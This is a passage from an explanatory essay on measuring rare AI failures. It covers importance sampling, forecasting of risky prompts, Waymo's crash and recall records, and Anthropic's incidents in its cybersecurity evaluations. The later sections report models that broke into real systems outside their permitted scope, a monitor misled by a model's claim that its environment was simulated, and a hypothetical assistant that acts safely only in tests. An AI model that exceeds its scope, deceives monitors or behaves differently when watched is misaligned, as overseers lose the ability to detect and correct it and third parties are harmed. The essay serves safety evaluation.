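Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with a less safe version of the same model as the proposal distribution. To make this version, they took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often. This technique, called activation steering, requires access to the model's weights but no further training.

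For example, if the steered model begins its answer with "Sure" 500 times as often as the ordinary model, and both continue in the same way, a harmful answer from the steered model that begins with "Sure" counts as 1/500 of a failure.

In real experiments, the weight of an answer is a product with one factor for every token, so small differences between the models compound. If the ordinary model is 10% more likely than the steered model to write each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 14,000. Angell and colleagues therefore let the steered model write only the beginning of the answer and then switch to the ordinary model, which makes all later factors equal to 1.

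They also mix the two models, as described earlier, but separately for each token. If the ordinary model has a share λ of the mixture, each token before the switch can multiply the weight by up to 1/λ. With λ = 0.5 and 20 tokens, the cap is about a million, whereas mixing whole answers would cap the weight at 2. The safeguard is therefore much weaker than in Hesterberg's method.

A version of the cross-entropy method used a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point, and these settings were then applied to all the requests. With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates agreed with the counts from 10,000 answers. The method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to ordinary questions, where it helped most when the behavior was rare.

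#### Where the estimates could be wrong

The agreement is least informative for the rarest responses. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000, which made up 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. A request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer is therefore included only about one time in ten, and when it is, its brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate from the steered model was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting harmful answers in any feasible number of samples.

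In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) got worse results when they tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged five estimates, each from 1,024 samples, and compared the averages with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. The averages were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods.

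Harmful answers were fairly common in these tests, at 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. With the same number of samples, random simulation would have had relative standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so it would probably have done better in all three cases. But the steered model gave harmful answers to the disinformation prompts in only 2.3% of its runs, slightly less often than the ordinary model. Steering is supposed to raise that rate, so poor settings may explain much of the error.

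Samples drawn for one definition of failure can give a poor estimate for another. In a task about toxic stories, Liu and colleagues drew samples for a strict definition and reused them for a looser one, under which failures were 6.6 times as common. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low because the proposal had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition. A developer who revises the failure check may therefore need new samples.

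#### Reaching one in a billion

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the failure and use that copy as the proposal. Unlike steering, this doesn't require examples of the failure. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of output, some as rare as one in a billion, using reference probabilities that they estimated independently. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random simulation, even counting the training.

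The estimates were still rough. With the small model GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. The largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking so many estimates takes a lot of sampling.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

A model in use receives far more prompts than any developer can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers both rare prompts and rare responses by studying how f(x), the chance that prompt x gets a bad response, varies across prompts. From a small random set of prompts, it forecasts the highest f(x) in a much larger set.

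They first convert each f into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln f),

which rises as f rises. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that among the riskiest prompts the share S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows a simple rule:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

The riskiest of n prompts should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast,

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

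Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then convert ψₙ back into a probability. The formula implies that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln f by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has an f of 10^-6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has an f of 10^-4, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast f for the riskiest prompt is then about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

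#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used up to 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, written by another model to draw out information. To save computing, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

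Over all combinations of test size, target size and model, 72% of forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ones.

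A smaller and more realistic test used 100 to 500 sampled answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term from the correct instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Forecasts can also help direct an adversarial search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a fixed budget was better spent on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

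#### Why a forecast is weaker than a bound

When its assumptions hold, a 95% upper limit from random simulation will, for any system, be too low at most one time in twenty. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low about one time in three, and nothing guarantees a similar error rate for another model or kind of failure.

In return, a forecast gives a more specific prediction. Suppose none of 900 random prompts has an f above 50%. By the 3/n limit, at most 1 prompt in 300 does, which still allows 300 such prompts among 90,000. A forecast may predict none, but only by assuming that the riskiest prompts in the small set show how risk rises in the larger one.

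That assumption can fail undetected. Suppose the model always gives a harmful answer when the request is in a certain cipher, which 1 prompt in 10,000 uses. A set of 900 prompts misses the cipher 91% of the time, and the forecast is then the same as it would be without the fault, even though about nine in 90,000 prompts will use the cipher. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail. They also tested only prompts from the same source as the test set, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

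Angell and colleagues made a related forecast. Writing F(τ) for the share of tested prompts whose f is at most τ, they estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ as

1 − F(τ)^n.

This worked well on data made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random into 30% for testing and 70% for checking. But almost every request appears in both sets in different words, so the check shows little about new requests. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest f in the test set, so it can't predict a prompt riskier than those already tested.

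### A search needs a good guide

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid relying on a fallible judge by using chess, where the rules determine whether a move is legal. They trained 24 language models on lists of moves. An adversary plays White, makes only legal moves, and succeeds if the model replies with an illegal one. In the main tests the model always plays its most probable move, so it gives the same reply whenever a game is repeated, and any failure comes from a rare prompt.

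The strongest adversary checks every legal move and plays the one most likely to make the model reply with an illegal move. Another plays the move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, since this may lead to unfamiliar positions. A third uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts the board position from the model's activations, and plays the move that makes the probe most wrong. The table gives success rates over 1,000 openings for two models. The last two columns are for the same model, with openings from its training games and with random openings of 30 moves per player, respectively.

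| How the adversary chooses its move | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Same model, random openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal reply most likely | 97% | 39% | 86% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Least likely according to the model | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Probe most wrong | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| Most likely according to the model | 17% | 29% | 35% |

For most of the 24 models, playing the least likely move worked about as well as playing at random, and for the two models in the table it worked worse. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the moves to which a model assigns low probability are, for that model, more or less random. The probe guided the search poorly because the position it decodes seems to have little effect on the model's choice of move. An adversarial search can therefore do worse than random testing if it follows a signal that has little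 to do with failure.

A guide can also work in one setting but not another. When the model trained on 10 million random games drew its reply from its four most probable options, the least-likely-move adversary succeeded in 94% of games, compared with 70% for random moves.

The strongest adversary has a computational advantage because it runs the model on every legal move before choosing one. Even so, it found no illegal reply in 61% of games against the model trained on human games. Models trained on the larger sets of games also make legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Random openings showed that the model trained on human games knew the rules less well than a tester might have concluded from these results.

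#### Finding failures without measuring them well

Liu and colleagues describe a guide that found many failures but estimated their rate poorly. Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, is related to multilevel splitting. It generates many answers at once and regularly sorts the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies answers from groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, adjusting the answers' weights so that the estimate stays unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

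One experiment compared several ways of forming groups, using a story opening that a small model continues in a toxic way about once in 80,000 runs. With random groups, 91% of estimates were zero. Grouping by a toxicity classifier's score for the unfinished text made 97% of the final stories toxic, but the estimate was 0.38 times as efficient as random simulation. Early in a story, the score gives little information about how the story will end. Grouping by the model's activations at first and by the toxicity score later made the method about twice as efficient as random simulation.

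#### Red-teaming at equal cost

Few experiments compare automated red-teaming (adversarial search for harmful outputs) with random prompts under equal budgets. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, each with the same budget. Its automated search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, 18 for attacks built from templates and 12 for human experts. The paper also reports that its search had a higher discovery rate than a random baseline.

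These counts are good evidence that the search is efficient, but they don't show what share of the model's vulnerabilities it found, because the total is unknown. In Wu and Hilton's experiment, which had reference counts, guided search also beat random prompts at a similar number of model calls, but only for single-token outputs from very small models.

### Prompts outside the tested set

Measuring f(x) accurately for one prompt gives little information about its value even for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

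Ordinary sampling confirmed that such changes matter. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests. With the riskiest rewording of each request, that rose to 61%. The researchers chose these rewordings by estimated f, so an accurate estimate of rare responses can also guide a search for bad prompts.

Wu and Hilton's estimates cover prompts they never ran, but only as a total over a stated distribution. In their distributions, each token is drawn independently, whereas tokens in real sentences depend on one another. The chess experiments prove that failures exist but put no limit on how many remain or how often they would occur in ordinary games.

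To estimate p for real use, a tester needs prompts drawn from real use. Suppose the tester draws m such prompts and runs each one k times. The share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance

Var(f)/m + E[f(1 − f)]/(mk),

where Var(f) measures how much the chance of failure differs between prompts and E is the average over prompts. For a fixed total of mk runs, the variance is smallest when k is 1, so new prompts are worth more than repeats. Repeats are useful for other purposes, such as making forecasts or identifying the prompts that need attention.

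The importance sampling over responses that Angell and colleagues use can reduce only the second term. If one prompt in 10,000 causes nearly all the failures, a random set of 313 prompts will miss it 97% of the time, even if the tester measures f perfectly for every prompt in the set.

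## Evidence from systems in use

A system in use takes its inputs from the operating distribution, so nobody has to model that distribution. A large fleet also produces more runs than most tests can. The best-documented example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, at about 3 instead of 58. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

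Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records for the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then adds unreported crashes, because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without this addition, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't add unreported crashes when comparing crashes that set off an airbag, and the reduction there is still 82%.

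IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, also found that the company's cars crashed less than human drivers, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

Three areas had no serious-injury crashes at all in Waymo's data. The 3/n formula shows that these clean records differ greatly in value.

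| Area | Miles driven | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record puts the cars' rate below a third of the human rate. The Atlanta record is too short to show that the cars are any safer than people. Waymo also has too few miles to compare deaths separately, as expected from RAND's estimate that this would take 275 million miles even if no one died.

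Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, rather than these crash rates to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It describes the evidence only in general terms, as experience from roads and simulation and a set of tests that each new version must pass. It doesn't say how much of the evidence comes from random simulation and how much from adversarial search.

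In one experiment, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like adversarial search, this method concentrates on dangerous situations. But these are all situations in which human drivers crashed, so the experiment could easily miss a fault that only the software has.

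### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven only limited miles on them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 freeway failures from the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

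On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson cites repeated entries into active construction zones, despite corrective measures after incidents in May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

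Twelve of the 13 spring cases happened on two days. Cars with the same software that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so seven entries in one day are closer to one independent draw than to seven. The November cases also show that it is hard to meet the discovery-floor theorem's condition that repaired failures stay repaired. Either the June update didn't fully work, or the new closures differed from the old ones in a way the update didn't cover.

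None of this contradicts the 82% figure. The crash comparison covers surface streets, while the closures were on freeways. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. Even a fault that did cause crashes on surface streets might not change the figure, since five more injury crashes would still leave the reduction at 82% after rounding.

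Closures also add little to p, even if cars often fail at them, because cars seldom encounter them. Two other Waymo recalls involve similarly specific situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that moved off before a stopped school bus had finished signaling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

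The report on the spring closures gives no rate per freeway mile and no human rate for comparison, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars enter closures more often than human drivers do. The DMV still had reason to act, since construction workers were in the closed lanes and the same mistake could recur across the fleet.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found failures in a situation that its testers had not considered. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses exercises with fictional targets to test how well the model can break into computers. The instructions for some of these exercises described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. Several models then broke into the systems of real organizations, causing real harm, although this happened during tests rather than ordinary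 use.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

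Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to what a model does once it is in this situation. In September, Anthropic reported results from a simulated version, an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The failure was therefore rare mainly because the situation was rare. The percentages are probably too high, though, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior.

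Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. This situation was outside the testers' input space, so neither random simulation nor adversarial search of that space could have found the failure. Anthropic has since added such cases to its tests but expects that other gaps remain.

The failure check was also unreliable. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning included the claim that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the claim as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

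### Systems that recognize a test

In these incidents, models treated real systems as part of a test. Testers face a different problem when a system correctly recognizes a test and behaves better there than in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Such behavior can also evolve without being programmed. In one experiment, researchers tried to select against fast replication in digital organisms, which evolved to replicate slowly only during the test episodes.

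The effect on a test can be written by giving each input two chances of failure, f_test(x) and f_use(x). Random simulation then estimates

Σ P(x) · f_test(x), when the tester wants Σ P(x) · f_use(x).

If a system behaves differently when it is being tested, more random runs give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests without bringing that estimate closer to its failure rate in use. Importance sampling has the same problem, because its weights correct for how often the test draws an input, not for a change in the system's behavior. An adversarial search may do even worse. The system can detect the test from the search's unusual inputs, and if it then behaves well every time, the results give no information about where to search next. Even testing every possible input without finding a failure would prove only that the system never fails while it is being tested.

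#### A game with 1,000 tests

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with an AI coding assistant. A company runs it on 1,000 tests, releases it only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gains one point each time it writes vulnerable code in use, and nothing otherwise.

If the assistant can always tell a test from real use, it writes secure code in every test and vulnerable code afterwards. The test results then give no information about how it will behave in use.

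If it can never tell them apart, it has to choose one failure probability, p, for both. Its expected score is

(1 − p)^1,000 · p · 10,000,

which is highest when p is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it writes vulnerable code about 10 times. Here the 3/n limit still works. A clean record puts p at no more than 3 in 1,000, and the true value is about 1 in 1,000.

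The most troubling case is in between. Suppose that 1 real task in 1,000 contains a clear sign that it is real, and that no test ever does. The assistant's best strategy is then to write secure code until it sees that sign, so it is certain to pass and still writes vulnerable code about 10 times in use. Running a million tests instead of 1,000 would not change this. If the clear signs appear only in tests, the assistant's best opportunity to misbehave is a task without one. More tests can then help, because the assistant may misbehave on tests that happen to lack a sign.

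Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Those runs don't show how often the same models would take such actions if they believed their surroundings were real.

#### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from use. Developers can build more realistic tests or restrict the system's inputs in use to resemble those in tests. Kovařík and colleagues also recommend keeping test material out of training data, since a model trained on material about a benchmark may recognize it.

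They call for better measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use. Anthropic's investigation used a related method, replaying key moments from the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. More evidence that the target was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% of replays before, 67% after), but a notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%. Such experiments can show which signs affect a model's behavior, but only among the signs that researchers think to change.

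Other remedies reduce the reliance on tests. A weaker but trusted model could supervise a stronger one, or formal verification could limit the system's actions. Examining a model's internal activity might also expose deception, but Kovařík and colleagues warn that a capable system could adapt to that too.

Some researchers expect that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough. Others argue that a sufficiently capable system will always find some sign of a test, so better tests would only create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for the second view far from conclusive. AI will probably make it easier both to build realistic tests and to detect them, and nobody knows which will improve faster.

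### What a record of use leaves out

Using a system reveals a failure only if somebody notices and reports it. The intrusions by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months, even though every run left a transcript.

The system also changes while the record accumulates, so Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software versions. Waymo says that separating the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that recent versions account for a growing share. But Littlewood and Strigini's objection still applies, since a clean record for old software doesn't show that a new version is safe. The conditions of use change too. The cities in the data have little snow, so the crash rates don't show how the cars would perform in a snowy city.

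Finally, the first sign of a failure in use may be the harm itself. Waymo made its first freeway repair after 13 cars had driven into construction zones, and Anthropic added its new tests after models had broken into real organizations' systems. Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 closure, so Waymo could learn from it with little harm, but that would not be possible with a failure that kills people the first time it happens.
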